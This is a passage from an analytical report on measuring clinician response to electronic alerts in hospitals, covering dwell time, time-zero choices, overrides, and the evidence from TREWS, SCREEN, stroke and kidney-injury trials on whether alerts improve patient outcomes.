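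The time from alert to treatment includes delays after the alert but not those before it, which can be most of the wait. Martin-Rico, Valdivia-Perez and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm for early detection*, describe a sepsis alert in the emergency department of a hospital in Denia, Spain. In 2013 the alert fired a mean of 167 minutes after the patient arrived, so an interval would have to start at arrival to include that delay.

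### Dwell time

Alert dwell time is the time between an alert appearing on the screen and the user dismissing it. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015) showed in *Alert dwell time* that analysts can compute it from ordinary log files. For 25,965 drug-interaction alerts over three years, they reported a median of 8 seconds and a range of 1 to 4,913 seconds (about 82 minutes). The longest times presumably come from people who left the window open and did something else.

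Dwell time is attractive because a logged click doesn't show whether the doctor read the alert, and very short times help to judge that. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics between June 2015 and November 2016. Clinicians closed 67% of the inpatient pop-ups in under three seconds, and 26% in under two. Elias and colleagues think many of the fastest dismissals were habitual, though they can't rule out that clinicians take in a familiar alert at a glance.

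Familiarity shortens dwell time. When Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure during the 2015–16 study, clinicians kept it open for a median of 10 seconds in the first two months and 6 seconds from the third month on. They may have been reading less carefully or have learned where to click. McDaniel and colleagues also found shorter times for the ten most frequent interactions than for those that came up only once, which fits either explanation.

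Long dwell times are harder to interpret because they include the time spent closing the alert. At Duke in 2015–16, the median dwell time was 2.2 seconds for inpatient alerts that clinicians accepted and 7.1 seconds for those that required a typed reply or a choice from a menu. A hospital could therefore raise its dwell times by requiring a reason for every override, even if clinicians thought no more about the patient. Patient safety alerts stayed open longer than other alerts in those years, but Elias and colleagues point out that they were also rarer and more likely to require typing.

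Speed is not peculiar to overrides either. Duke's clinicians cancelled or closed inpatient alerts in a median of 2.5 seconds in 2015–16, slightly longer than they took to accept them. If a short dwell time means that nobody read the alert, much of the compliance was as unread as the overrides. (Many of these alerts asked for missing data such as the patient's weight, which takes little thought.)

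Doctors also think about patients after closing an alert. A doctor who dismisses an alert in two seconds and then checks the kidney results has given it more thought than one who leaves it open while answering the phone. Audit logs, which record every screen a user visits, can help show what a doctor did after closing an alert. In the 2019 audit-log study, alerts stayed on display for a median of 15 seconds even when the physician didn't go on to the patient's record.

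*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023) avoids mixing different tasks by calculating handling time separately for alerts that clinicians completed and alerts that they postponed. Elias and colleagues could not determine whether the time spent on an alert (dwell time) was related to its effect on care. Dwell time is still useful for finding long warnings that people close almost at once, but a long dwell time is poor evidence of careful thought.

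### Choosing time zero

The invented patient gets the antibiotic at 12:10 whatever the analyst decides. Whether the hospital met a one-hour limit depends on time zero.

| Time zero | Counting starts | Minutes to first dose | Within one hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 10:00 | 130 | No |
| First sign of organ dysfunction | 10:10 | 120 | No |
| Last of the sepsis criteria | 11:05 | 65 | No |
| Alert | 11:15 | 55 | Yes |
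| Antibiotic order | 11:30 | 40 | Yes |

SEP-1, a measure of sepsis care that the US Medicare agency introduced in October 2015, counts time from when a patient meets the last of the sepsis criteria. The criteria are a documented suspicion of infection, at least two signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast pulse, and at least one sign of organ dysfunction, all within six hours of each other. The invented patient had the physical signs at 10:10, but the doctor did not document a suspicion of infection until 11:05, so SEP-1 would count from 11:05. *Impact of a Mental Health Diagnosis on Emergency Department Adherence* (2022) assessed the SEP-1 three-hour bundle but counted from the earliest organ dysfunction, which would give this patient's doctors 55 minutes less. *Impact of an evidence‐based sepsis pathway on paediatric hospital clinical practice*, an Australian study from 2025, counted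 from when staff recognized sepsis.

*Reducing mortality in severe sepsis*, a Portuguese study from 2010, argues for using arrival as time zero when patients caught the infection outside the hospital. Counting from diagnosis may falsely reassure doctors, because someone who takes three hours to notice sepsis and then acts at once still records a very short time. The study acknowledges that this choice may have made compliance look worse. Arrival makes no sense as time zero for a patient who comes in with a broken hip and develops sepsis on the third day.

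When the alert is time zero, a change to the software can move the starting point. Suppose an update makes the alert fire at 10:45, half an hour earlier than before, and the patient gets the antibiotic at 11:50, 20 minutes earlier than before. The time from arrival to treatment falls from 130 to 110 minutes, but the time from alert to treatment rises from 55 to 65 minutes and now exceeds the limit. A hospital that compared the two versions by time from alert to treatment would choose the old one, even though the patient waited 20 minutes longer with it.

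Reviewers applying the same definition of time zero can still arrive at different times. In *Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance rates*, Rhee, Brown and colleagues (2018) examined 80 SEP-1 cases from three US hospitals in the second half of 2016. For each case, the hospital's official reviewer and two clinicians separately determined time zero. All three agreed to within a minute in 29 of the 80 cases, and to within three hours in 54. The official reviewers decided that 19 of the 80 patients had received the full bundle on time, while the strictest clinicians at the three hospitals passed only 9.

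Reviewers had to find the first note that mentioned a possible infection, sometimes among dozens of notes that doctors had copied forward, and judge whether an organ problem was new. They agreed least often when sepsis began after admission, in only 4 of 25 such cases from 2016. The reviewers were clinicians with only an hour of training, so professional reviewers might have agreed more often. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (2021) instead checked whether patients received antibiotics and lactate tests within 24 hours, partly because time zero was so imprecise. This measure is more robust, but it can't distinguish a dose given after one hour from one given after twenty.

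Studies still differ in when they start measuring time to intervention. *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis*, a 2026 review of emergency department sepsis pathways, found that patients got antibiotics an average of 43 minutes sooner after hospitals introduced these pathways. Most of its studies counted from triage, but several counted from recognition or from when the patient met sepsis criteria. Because the review compares each hospital with its own past, differences in definitions between hospitals largely cancel out. In studies that counted from recognition, however, a pathway that led staff to recognize sepsis earlier would also have moved time zero, making the two periods harder to compare.

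### When treatment comes before the alert

Suppose the doctor had suspected sepsis immediately and the nurse had given the antibiotic at 10:50. The lactate result would still set off the alert at 11:15, so the time from alert to treatment would be minus 25 minutes. An analyst can keep the negative number, replace it with zero, or exclude the patient. A poorly written database query might instead use the first antibiotic dose after the alert, which is the second dose at 18:50, and return 455 minutes, so that the fastest care in any version of this example would be recorded as the slowest.

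Excluding patients whose antibiotics were ordered before the alert is reasonable if the hospital wants to know how doctors respond to the alert, since these doctors had already acted. If the hospital wants to know how quickly it treats sepsis, excluding them leaves out the patients it treated earliest. Arnold and Hollenberg kept these patients and sorted everyone by whether the antibiotic order came before or after the alert. In their 2011 data, 3.3% of patients with an order in the 24 hours before the alert died, compared with 8.9% of those with an order in the 12 hours after it. The groups may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that earlier treatment saved lives, but excluding the patients with early orders would have made the hospital look much worse.

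Time can also be measured relative to the clinician's own action. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (2023) sets time zero 15 minutes before the clinician ordered a blood culture or an antimicrobial, and plots whether each risk score crossed its threshold before or after that. The plot shows how often an alert based on the score would have come too late to inform the clinician. This time zero can't be used to measure how quickly the clinician acted, because the order always comes 15 minutes after it.

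### Overrides have no treatment time

A doctor who rightly overrides a sepsis alert gives no antibiotic, so the alert has no time to treatment. The analyst can exclude the alert from the measure or count it as a failure to treat within the time limit, but either choice makes the measure seriously misleading.

The alert from the earlier example fired for 135 of 1,000 patients, 40 with sepsis and 95 without. Three hypothetical wards each receive these 135 alerts and have one hour to give an antibiotic. On ward A, doctors treat all 40 patients with sepsis, 30 of them within the hour, and correctly override the other 95 alerts. On ward B, doctors follow every alert. They treat the patients with sepsis as ward A does, but also give antibiotics to the 95 patients without it, 71 of them within the hour. On ward C, doctors override the 95 irrelevant alerts and wrongly override 20 of the relevant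 ones. They treat the other 20 patients with sepsis, 18 of them within the hour.

| Ward | Share on time, dropping overrides | Share on time, counting overrides as failures |
|---|---|---|
| A, every alert judged correctly | 30 of 40 (75%) | 30 of 135 (22%) |
| B, every alert followed | 101 of 135 (75%) | 101 of 135 (75%) |
| C, half the relevant alerts missed | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 135 (13%) |

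If the hospital excludes overrides, ward C comes first even though 20 patients with sepsis went untreated, and wards A and B tie despite the 95 unnecessary courses of antibiotics. If the hospital counts overrides as failures, ward B comes first by a wide margin because its doctors never overrode an alert. Ward A, where nobody made a wrong decision, can't score above 30% even if every patient with sepsis is treated at once. That limit is the alert's PPV, which is 30% in this example and was 19% among emergency admissions in Denia in 2013.

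Using a median does not help. If an override counts as a patient who never got treatment, 95 of ward A's 135 patients have no treatment time. The middle patient in the ranking, the 68th, is one of them, so the ward has no median. An analyst who wants one has to drop the overrides, which brings back the problem with ward C.

### Selecting patients by final diagnosis

Many studies avoid the problem by including only patients whose final diagnosis was sepsis. Martin-Rico and colleagues selected admissions due to sepsis and confirmed them by reading the charts. Hospitals that report SEP-1 start from diagnosis codes, and *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (2025) says that staff review up to 20 such cases a month.

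This works better than either rule in the table. All three wards have 40 patients with sepsis, so ward A scores 75% and ward C scores 45%, and overriding an irrelevant alert doesn't lower a ward's score. But ward B still scores 75%, because the sample leaves out the patients it treated needlessly. American hospitals had the same problem with an earlier rule that called for antibiotics within four hours for pneumonia. The time measure therefore needs an accompanying count of treated patients who turned out not to have the disease.

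The final diagnosis also gives the reviewer information that the doctor did not have. An override at 11:15 may have been sensible on the evidence available then, even if a blood culture came back positive the next day. The diagnosis can also depend on the alert, because an alert that prompts more testing will turn up mild cases that would otherwise have gone home without a sepsis code. Including these cases can change the average time to treatment.

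Comparing sepsis patients for whom the alert fired with those for whom it did not can also mislead. In Denia in 2013, the median time from arrival to antibiotic was 259 minutes when the alert fired and 417 minutes when it did not. Martin-Rico and colleagues attribute the difference to the alert. But the alert fired when a patient had the textbook signs of sepsis. Patients without those signs were probably also harder for doctors to recognize, and would have waited longer with or without the software.

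### Patients who leave before treatment

Some patients die, transfer to another hospital or go home before anyone treats them. The analyst knows only that their time to treatment was longer than their time under observation. Statisticians call such a time censored. Suppose five patients with sepsis get an antibiotic after 30, 40, 50, 70 and 90 minutes, and two others transfer out after 80 and 100 minutes without one. The median is 50 minutes if the analyst drops those two patients but 70 if they are kept, because both waited more than 70 minutes.

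Survival analysis, a set of methods for incomplete (censored) times, counts each patient as waiting until the last moment of observation. It assumes that patients who leave would have had about the same chance of treatment as those who stay. This can be true of a patient transferred because of a bed shortage, but not of one who goes home because the doctor found no infection, since that patient was not waiting for an antibiotic. Treating justified overrides as censored times would therefore wrongly count these patients as waiting for treatment.

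*Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* (2024) measures how many days an alert remains displayed during a hospital stay. The median was 3 days. The analysis excluded the 16.3% of alerts triggered by one-time prescriptions. Such an alert may disappear because the prescription has ended, so its disappearance is weak evidence that a doctor responded. The analysis also excluded the 1.9% of alerts that first appeared on the day of discharge, which left no later hospital day to observe.

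### Medians and time limits

Hospitals usually summarize treatment times as a median or as the share of patients treated within a time limit, and one measure can improve while the other stays the same. Suppose ten patients get antibiotics after 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 50, 65, 70, 75 and 80 minutes. The median is 50 minutes, and six of the ten are treated within an hour. If staff cut only the 65- and 70-minute times, to 55 and 58 minutes, eight of the ten are treated within an hour but the median is still 50 minutes.

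*The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* (Suttapanit, Dangprasert and colleagues, 2022) reports a difference of this kind from an emergency department in Bangkok. Until late October 2019, nurses there alerted doctors to possible sepsis based on a short bedside score or their own suspicion. From 30 October they used the Ramathibodi score, which gives points for abnormal vital signs and mental state, and raised the alert at four points or more. Time was measured from arrival. The share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour was 61.4% before the change and 79.5% in the last two months of 2019. The median times to antibiotics for the same periods of 2019 were 50 and 45 minutes, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.112).

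A p-value of 0.112 doesn't show that the two periods were equally fast. But because the medians are so close, most of the apparent gain must have been among patients who had been waiting longer than the median. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of patients, would show this directly, but the paper's figures for it can't be right. For the earlier period, the paper reports a range of 46 to 56 minutes. If only 61.4% of patients had antibiotics by 60 minutes in that part of 2019, the upper end must be above 60 minutes. These figures look more like a confidence interval for the median.

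The larger problem is that the two groups contained different patients, because the new score changed who entered the sepsis protocol. Patients in the later period of 2019 had a faster pulse (median 116 against 106) and higher lactate, and doctors tend to treat obviously ill patients sooner. Suttapanit and colleagues therefore matched patients from the two periods on 21 characteristics, which left 153 in each group. Among the matched patients, 80.4% of those treated before the change got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 79.7% of those treated after it.

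The gain of 18 percentage points came mostly from a change in which patients were counted. Matching removed 150 patients from the earlier period of 2019, and by subtraction, only 63 of them (42%) had received antibiotics within an hour.

In the matched groups, by contrast, the share of patients given antibiotics within an hour was nearly identical before and after the change in 2019, but the median time rose from 35 to 45 minutes (p < 0.001). A delay from 35 to 45 minutes is still within the hour, so it doesn't affect the share. Suttapanit and colleagues also excluded patients with no recorded antibiotic time, so a patient who never received an antibiotic could not count against either period.

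A time limit makes sense when delay is known to start doing harm at about that point. Otherwise, a 60-minute limit separates 59 minutes from 61, though the difference has little clinical meaning, and counts 61 minutes and six hours as the same failure. Hospitals don't have to choose between reporting a median and setting a limit. If they plot the cumulative share of patients treated against minutes since time zero, they can read the median and the result for any limit off the curve.

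### Two trials with a fixed starting point

Stroke software allows a cleaner test of speed because the starting point, the patient's arrival at the hospital, is hard to dispute. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied a program that checks brain scans for a blocked large artery and sends an alert to the stroke team's phones. Four hospitals in the Houston area switched it on one after another between January 2021 and February 2022, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. The time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy, a procedure to remove the clot, was 11.2 minutes shorter with the software (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2).

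Arrival comes before the alert, so the software could not change the starting point of the measurement, and the staggered start helps separate its effect from a general improvement over time. The program also came with a group messaging system, which may account for part of the gain. The trial counted only the 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, so the 11 minutes leave out any time staff lost checking false alerts and alerts that the team rightly dismissed. The trial found no clear difference in disability after 90 days, but it was too small to rule one out.

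A larger and more recent trial shows how much the result depends on where the interval ends. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), Woznitza, Smith and colleagues analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by primary care practices in the UK. On randomly chosen days, software moved X-rays with suspicious findings up the radiologists' list. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 to 34 hours, according to *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, a summary from UCLH BRC, the research centre at the London hospital that led the trial.

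Later steps did not speed up. The median time from X-ray to CT scan was 53 days with and without prioritization. Among the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritization and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Selecting patients by final diagnosis is less likely to bias the comparison here than in Denia, because random assignment of days should have put similar patients in both groups. The trial left the rest of the pathway unchanged, and getting a report 13 hours sooner makes little difference to a patient who then waits weeks for a scan.

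## Whether compliance and speed go with better patient outcomes

A few hours made little difference in the chest X-ray trial, but they can matter in sepsis. Most research on whether responding to an alert helps the patient is about sepsis. Researchers often compare patients whose doctors followed an alert with patients whose doctors did not. This comparison is easy to make from the log, but doctors choose which alerts to follow, so the two groups of patients differ from the start.

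### Two studies of TREWS

TREWS, the machine learning sepsis alert, went live in stages at five Johns Hopkins hospitals between April 2018 and May 2019. The alert is a passive icon in the patient list that the doctor can ignore. By March 2020 the software had screened 469,419 hospital encounters. The researchers later applied fixed criteria to the 2018–20 records and identified sepsis in 9,805 encounters, of which TREWS had flagged 8,033 (82%).

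The TREWS team published one study of how doctors used the tool and another of patient outcomes. The first, which produced the 89% evaluation rate and the 38% confirmation rate, also looked at 3,775 patients with sepsis from 2018–20 who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. The adjusted median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00) when a doctor confirmed sepsis within three hours than when a doctor dismissed the alert or nobody evaluated it within that time.

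The other study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis from the same period. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a doctor confirmed within three hours. If prompt confirmation caused all of that difference, it saved about one life for every 30 patients who received it.

Some of the researchers stood to gain from a good result. Johns Hopkins licensed the technology to Bayesian Health, which team member Suchi Saria founded. Saria, her colleague Katharine Henry and the university are entitled to revenue under the licence, and the university owns equity in the company. The team disclosed these interests, and they don't make the findings wrong. But the same people chose the comparison group and the adjustments, so a replication by outsiders would be stronger evidence than another paper from the team.

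*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* also overstates the mortality finding by describing it as the result of a trial that showed reduced sepsis mortality. The study followed a cohort of patients and recorded what their doctors chose to do, without assigning which alerts would be confirmed or left alone.

### What a confirmation says about the patient

In 2018–20, the comparison group for the 1.85 hours included both 740 alerts that nobody evaluated within three hours and at least 712 that a doctor evaluated in time and dismissed. Doctors who never saw the icon may have been busy elsewhere, but those who opened the page and decided that the patient did not have sepsis had a reason to hold back antibiotics, even if the records later showed they were wrong.

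The team also compared all alerts that doctors evaluated within three hours, whatever they decided, with alerts that nobody evaluated in that time. This reduced the difference in 2018–20 antibiotic times from 1.85 to 1.12 hours. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the effect of answering an alert, because the comparison doesn't sort patients by the doctor's diagnosis. A doctor who confirms sepsis has usually just decided to give antibiotics, so the confirmation and a quick order after it record nearly the same decision. The order may even have come first, since the study excluded patients with an order before the alert but not those with an order before the evaluation.

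When comparing deaths, the main worry is that doctors confirm easy cases sooner, and the TREWS data support this. Doctors were more likely to dismiss the alert for septic patients who lacked some of the typical symptoms. They were also more likely to dismiss it for septic patients who were severely ill overall, perhaps because another illness seemed to explain the abnormal measurements. Both groups could be at higher risk of death however the doctor responds to the alert.

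An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 600 have a clear clinical picture and 10% of them die. The other 400 have an unclear picture and 16% of them die. Doctors confirm 90% of the clear cases and 40% of the unclear ones, and confirmation does not affect survival.

| | Clear cases | Unclear cases | Expected deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
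| Alert confirmed | 540 | 160 | 80 | 11.4% |
| Alert not confirmed | 60 | 240 | 44 | 14.8% |

Mortality is 3.4 points lower in the confirmed group even though confirming did nothing. An analyst who compared the groups separately for clear and unclear cases would find no difference. Analysts use statistical adjustment to make this kind of comparison, and it works to the extent that they can tell from the record which cases were clear.

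In their 2018–20 analysis of antibiotic times, the TREWS team adjusted for age, chronic illness, a standard score of acute severity, sepsis symptoms, and other diagnoses that could explain those symptoms. They also adjusted for the shift, the number of recent alerts and admissions on the unit, whether the patient was in the emergency department, and whether the doctor had used TREWS recently. They excluded patients who already had an antibiotic order, since the alert could not have affected the first order. When they studied wrongly dismissed alerts, they required at least four days of antibiotics, or antibiotics until death or transfer, to make sure that the patient had a serious infection.

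Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* raised the objection that slow responses might come from short-staffed teams. Roy Adams, one of the researchers, replied that such environmental factors had little effect on how doctors responded, and that earlier research had linked rapid treatment to survival. The first part of his reply is mostly fair, because the doctor's own characteristics had the strongest association with whether an alert got a timely evaluation. But in 2018–20 doctors evaluated fewer alerts when their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours, and they dismissed more alerts for septic patients in the evening and at night.

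Differences between clinicians create a further problem. In 2018–20, emergency department staff and people who had recently used TREWS were each about 1.22 times as likely as others to evaluate an alert within three hours. These may be people who watch the record closely and act fast in general. If so, their patients would do better than average even without the alert, and the analysis would attribute the effect of their care to the alert. No analysis can adjust for what a doctor sees at the bedside but doesn't write down, such as grey skin or a patient who can no longer finish a sentence.

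The antibiotic study may be biased against TREWS because it left out septic patients who got no antibiotics in the 24 hours after the alert. That excludes any patient whose doctor dismissed the alert and left them untreated for two days, which is the worst mistake the study could have recorded.

### The alerts confirmed for patients without sepsis

Both outcome comparisons included only patients who turned out to have sepsis. Doctors confirmed 10,644 alerts in 2018–20, but 5,256 of these (49%) were for patients who did not meet the researchers' criteria for sepsis.

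Many of these confirmations may have been sensible. The criteria require signs of both infection and organ dysfunction, but a patient with a bad pneumonia needs antibiotics even without organ dysfunction. In some patients, early treatment may have prevented the organ damage that would have met the criteria. The researchers also say that experts disagree on the best way to identify sepsis from records. But the 5,256 presumably include cases where the patient had no infection and complying was a mistake.

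Harm to these patients could not affect either result. If an unnecessary antibiotic damaged a patient's kidneys or caused a severe bowel infection, the mortality comparison would still exclude that patient, because the patient never had sepsis. The TREWS team acknowledged that widespread use might lead doctors to rely too much on the alert and overprescribe antibiotics. They said they had no measure of overprescription and left the question to future work.

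In 2018–20, doctors dismissed 29% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who did have sepsis. The study can describe these errors in detail but doesn't count the opposite error, which biases any reading of it in favor of more compliance.

### For which patients speed matters

The case for responding quickly to a sepsis alert depends on antibiotics doing more good when given sooner. Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, tested this in 34,087 adults with suspected sepsis at emergency departments in San Diego and Irvine, California. They used two machine learning models to sort patients by how likely they were to have sepsis and to go into shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. One was COMPOSER, the model used in the San Diego alert. The table gives the results for San Diego between 2016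 and 2023.

| Risk group | Patients | Median hours to antibiotics | Died in hospital or went to hospice | Met sepsis criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock likely, sepsis probable | 3,645 | 1.7 | 23.2% | 73.6% |
| Shock likely, sepsis possible | 124 | 3.0 | 17.7% | 59.7% |
| Shock unlikely, sepsis probable | 14,761 | 2.8 | 5.0% | 36.0% |
| Shock unlikely, sepsis possible | 11,235 | 4.6 | 1.9% | 14.7% |

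In the table, the patients who waited the shortest time for antibiotics had by far the highest mortality, and those who waited longest had the lowest, probably because doctors act faster when patients look sicker. This bias runs in the opposite direction from the one in the TREWS example, where the easy cases had the better prognosis. An unadjusted link between speed and survival may therefore overstate or understate the benefit of speed, and a hospital can't assume that it is a conservative estimate.

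Gross and colleagues therefore compared fast and slow treatment within each group, adjusting for age, sex, chronic illness and organ function. In San Diego in 2016–23, patients with probable sepsis had lower mortality if they got antibiotics within an hour of triage, whether or not shock was likely. For patients with possible sepsis and a low risk of shock, mortality was about the same whether they got antibiotics within one hour or later, and whether they got them within three hours or later. The same was true for this low-risk group in Irvine in 2023–24.

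About 85% of the low-risk patients in San Diego in 2016–23 never met the criteria for sepsis. A doctor who waits for a blood test before treating a low-risk patient will usually spare them unnecessary antibiotics and, on this evidence, puts few lives at risk. Under a one-hour target, that wait would count as a failure. The target would make more sense for patients with probable sepsis, but even for them the evidence is observational. The study also excluded people who were already in shock when doctors first suspected sepsis, and people who received antibiotics before the signs used to define suspicion, so it provides little evidence about the most urgent cases.

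### A trial that switched the alert on ward by ward

If chance decides which alerts doctors see, they can't bias a comparison by choosing which ones to follow. Arabi and colleagues did this in SCREEN, a trial at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, published in March 2025. Their alert used a simple rule called qSOFA and fired when a ward patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and a changed mental state) within 12 hours. At first the software calculated the alert on every ward without displaying it. The researchers then switched the display on for groups of wards in random order between October 2019 and July 2021, which is called a stepped-wedge design.

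Of the 60,055 patients admitted in 2019–21, 3.2% of those on wards with a visible alert died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those on wards where the alert was silent. After adjustment for ward and calendar period, the risk of death was 15% lower with the visible alert (relative risk 0.85; 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive care research, estimates that this equals one death avoided for every 206 patients screened.

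Raw figures from a stepped-wedge trial are not a fair comparison, so a benefit that appears only after adjustment may still be real. Wards moved from silent to visible alerts and never back, so the visible periods came later on average, and the pandemic began during the trial. COVID-19 was present at admission in 11.8% of patients in the visible periods of 2019–21, compared with 5.2% in the silent ones. The share of patients with weakened immune systems was also higher in the visible periods, at 22.7% compared with 15.8%. If the later patients were sicker, equal raw mortality could hide a real benefit. The estimated size of that benefit depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the alert from that of the pandemic, and Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as only moderate for that reason.

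SCREEN included every admission, so it could detect harm to patients without sepsis, which a study limited to septic patients could have missed. The results may show some such harm. In 2019–21, the adjusted odds of a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel disease that often follows antibiotics, were 30% higher with the visible alert, the odds of starting dialysis were 20% higher, and the odds of an emergency call for a cardiac arrest were 24% higher. Other results favoured the alert, including less need for drugs to raise blood pressure and fewer new infections or colonizations with highly resistant bacteria. These findings are all uncertain because the events were rare and the same modelling problem applies to them.

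The trial also shows how far a click can be from a change in care. Among patients who triggered an alert in 2019–21, the visible display had these effects:

| | Silent alert | Visible alert |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor acknowledged the alert | 12.7% | 72.3% |
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 10.3% | 14.2% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 6.8% | 14.4% |
| New antibiotic during the ward stay | 72.2% | 80.8% |

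(Some alerts on silent wards were acknowledged, partly because patients moved between wards.) Acknowledgement rose by 60 percentage points and lactate testing by 4. A hospital that reported only acknowledgement would give the impression that care had changed greatly. If the alert did save lives, it did so through much smaller changes in treatment, or through closer attention to patients, which the table does not include.

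Smaller trials have tested speed more directly. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a cluster-randomized trial at one centre in Thailand, in which 68% of septic patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival with a machine learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. By three hours, the gap had narrowed to about 5.5 percentage points. This is decent evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it doesn't by itself show that patients benefited, and it covers only patients with sepsis.

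### Alerts that changed care and did not help

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Laboratories detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. An alert for this rise is easy to build and usually accurate, but the doctor's next step is less clear because the injury has many causes and no single treatment.

Wilson and colleagues ran the first randomized trial of such an alert at the University of Pennsylvania and published it in 2015. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, reports that 1,201 patients had an alert and 1,192 had usual care. The groups did not differ on a combined measure of creatinine rise, dialysis and death after seven days, or in the number of specialist consultations or kidney-damaging drugs prescribed. The alert apparently changed what doctors did very little, so the trial doesn't show whether changing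 their care would have helped.

Later trials did find changes in care. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a meta-analysis, found that doctors who got the alerts consulted kidney specialists more often, documented the injury more often and gave fewer patients certain painkillers afterwards. It also found that dialysis was more common with alerts, and concluded that the alerts probably do not cut the risk of death by as much as 10%. All the changes in practice would count as successes on a process measure.

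In ELAIA-1, a large trial published in 2021, more patients died with the alert than without it in non-teaching hospitals. The researchers believed that the harm was real and suggested unnecessary intravenous fluids as one possible cause. A doctor with no kidney specialist to call may feel obliged to respond to an alert, and fluids are easy to order. The finding comes from a subset of hospitals, so it may be due to chance. Still, it fits a plausible form of mistaken compliance, in which doctors respond to an accurate alert about a blood test by giving a treatment that is wrong for the patient.

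*The rate of acute kidney injury (AKI) alert detection* used data from a randomized trial of kidney alerts at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island to examine whether patients' prognosis varied with how many alerts their attending physicians detected. The trial randomized which patients got an alert but not which physicians noticed it, so this analysis has the same weakness as the TREWS studies.

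The clearest case of high compliance with a bad result is a 2010 trial by Strom and colleagues. Their alert, almost a hard stop, blocked orders that combined warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole unless the doctor took extra steps to override it. Doctors who got the alert gave up the combination far more often than doctors in the control group. But according to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, the alert caused clinically important treatment delays for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately, and the researchers ended the trial early.

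These four patients show that forcing a response to an alert can do harm when the recommendation doesn't fit. They are too few to show that the alert did more harm than good overall, since it may also have prevented some bleeding. Their doctors could have overridden an ordinary pop-up in seconds, but those justified overrides would have lowered the compliance rate.

The same review mentions an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after its introduction. The timing alone does not show whether the alert caused the increase, but a hospital that tracked only how many surgeons stopped the antibiotics on time would have missed the increase.

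### Why two reviews of sepsis alerts disagree

Two meta-analyses of sepsis alerts reached different conclusions about mortality. Joshi, Ashrafian and colleagues (2019), in *Digital Alerting and Outcomes in Patients With Sepsis*, found no significant reduction. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (risk ratio 0.81; 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91).

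| | Joshi and colleagues, 2019 | Kim and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Emergency departments and wards | Emergency departments only |
| Type of alert | Digital | Digital or manual |
| Studies included | 16, all before-and-after | 22, one of them randomized |
| Mortality | 11.4% lower, not significant | 19% lower, significant |
| Time to antibiotics | 126 minutes shorter, not significant | Significantly shorter |

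The two reviews' findings conflict less than they appear to. The confidence interval for Joshi and colleagues' 2019 mortality estimate runs from an 87% fall to a 65% rise. That range includes the later estimate of a 19% reduction, so the 2019 result is too imprecise to confirm it or rule it out. The 2019 estimate for time to antibiotics, a large improvement of 126 minutes, is also uncertain because it comes from three studies that differed a great deal. The 2024 review could draw on newer studies and covered only one setting, where patients and workflows are more alike. At least four studies appear in both reviews.

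Kim and colleagues (2024) found a significant fall in mortality with electronic alerts (0.78; 0.67 to 0.92) but not with manual ones, such as a call over the department's loudspeakers (0.86; 0.68 to 1.07). The first interval lies almost entirely within the second, so this is weak evidence that electronic alerts reduce mortality more than manual ones.

Pooling more studies makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove a bias that the studies share. Nearly all the studies in both reviews compared septic patients before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and the alert can change who counts as septic. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis in a year and 14 die, which matches the 14% average mortality in the 2024 review. The next year it introduces an alert, and the extra testing finds sepsis in 20 more patients with mild disease who would have recovered anyway. If 14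 patients still die, mortality falls from 14% to 11.7%, a risk ratio of 0.83, even though the alert prevented no deaths. Some of the pooled benefit could come from this effect. SCREEN avoided the problem because it counted deaths among all admissions.

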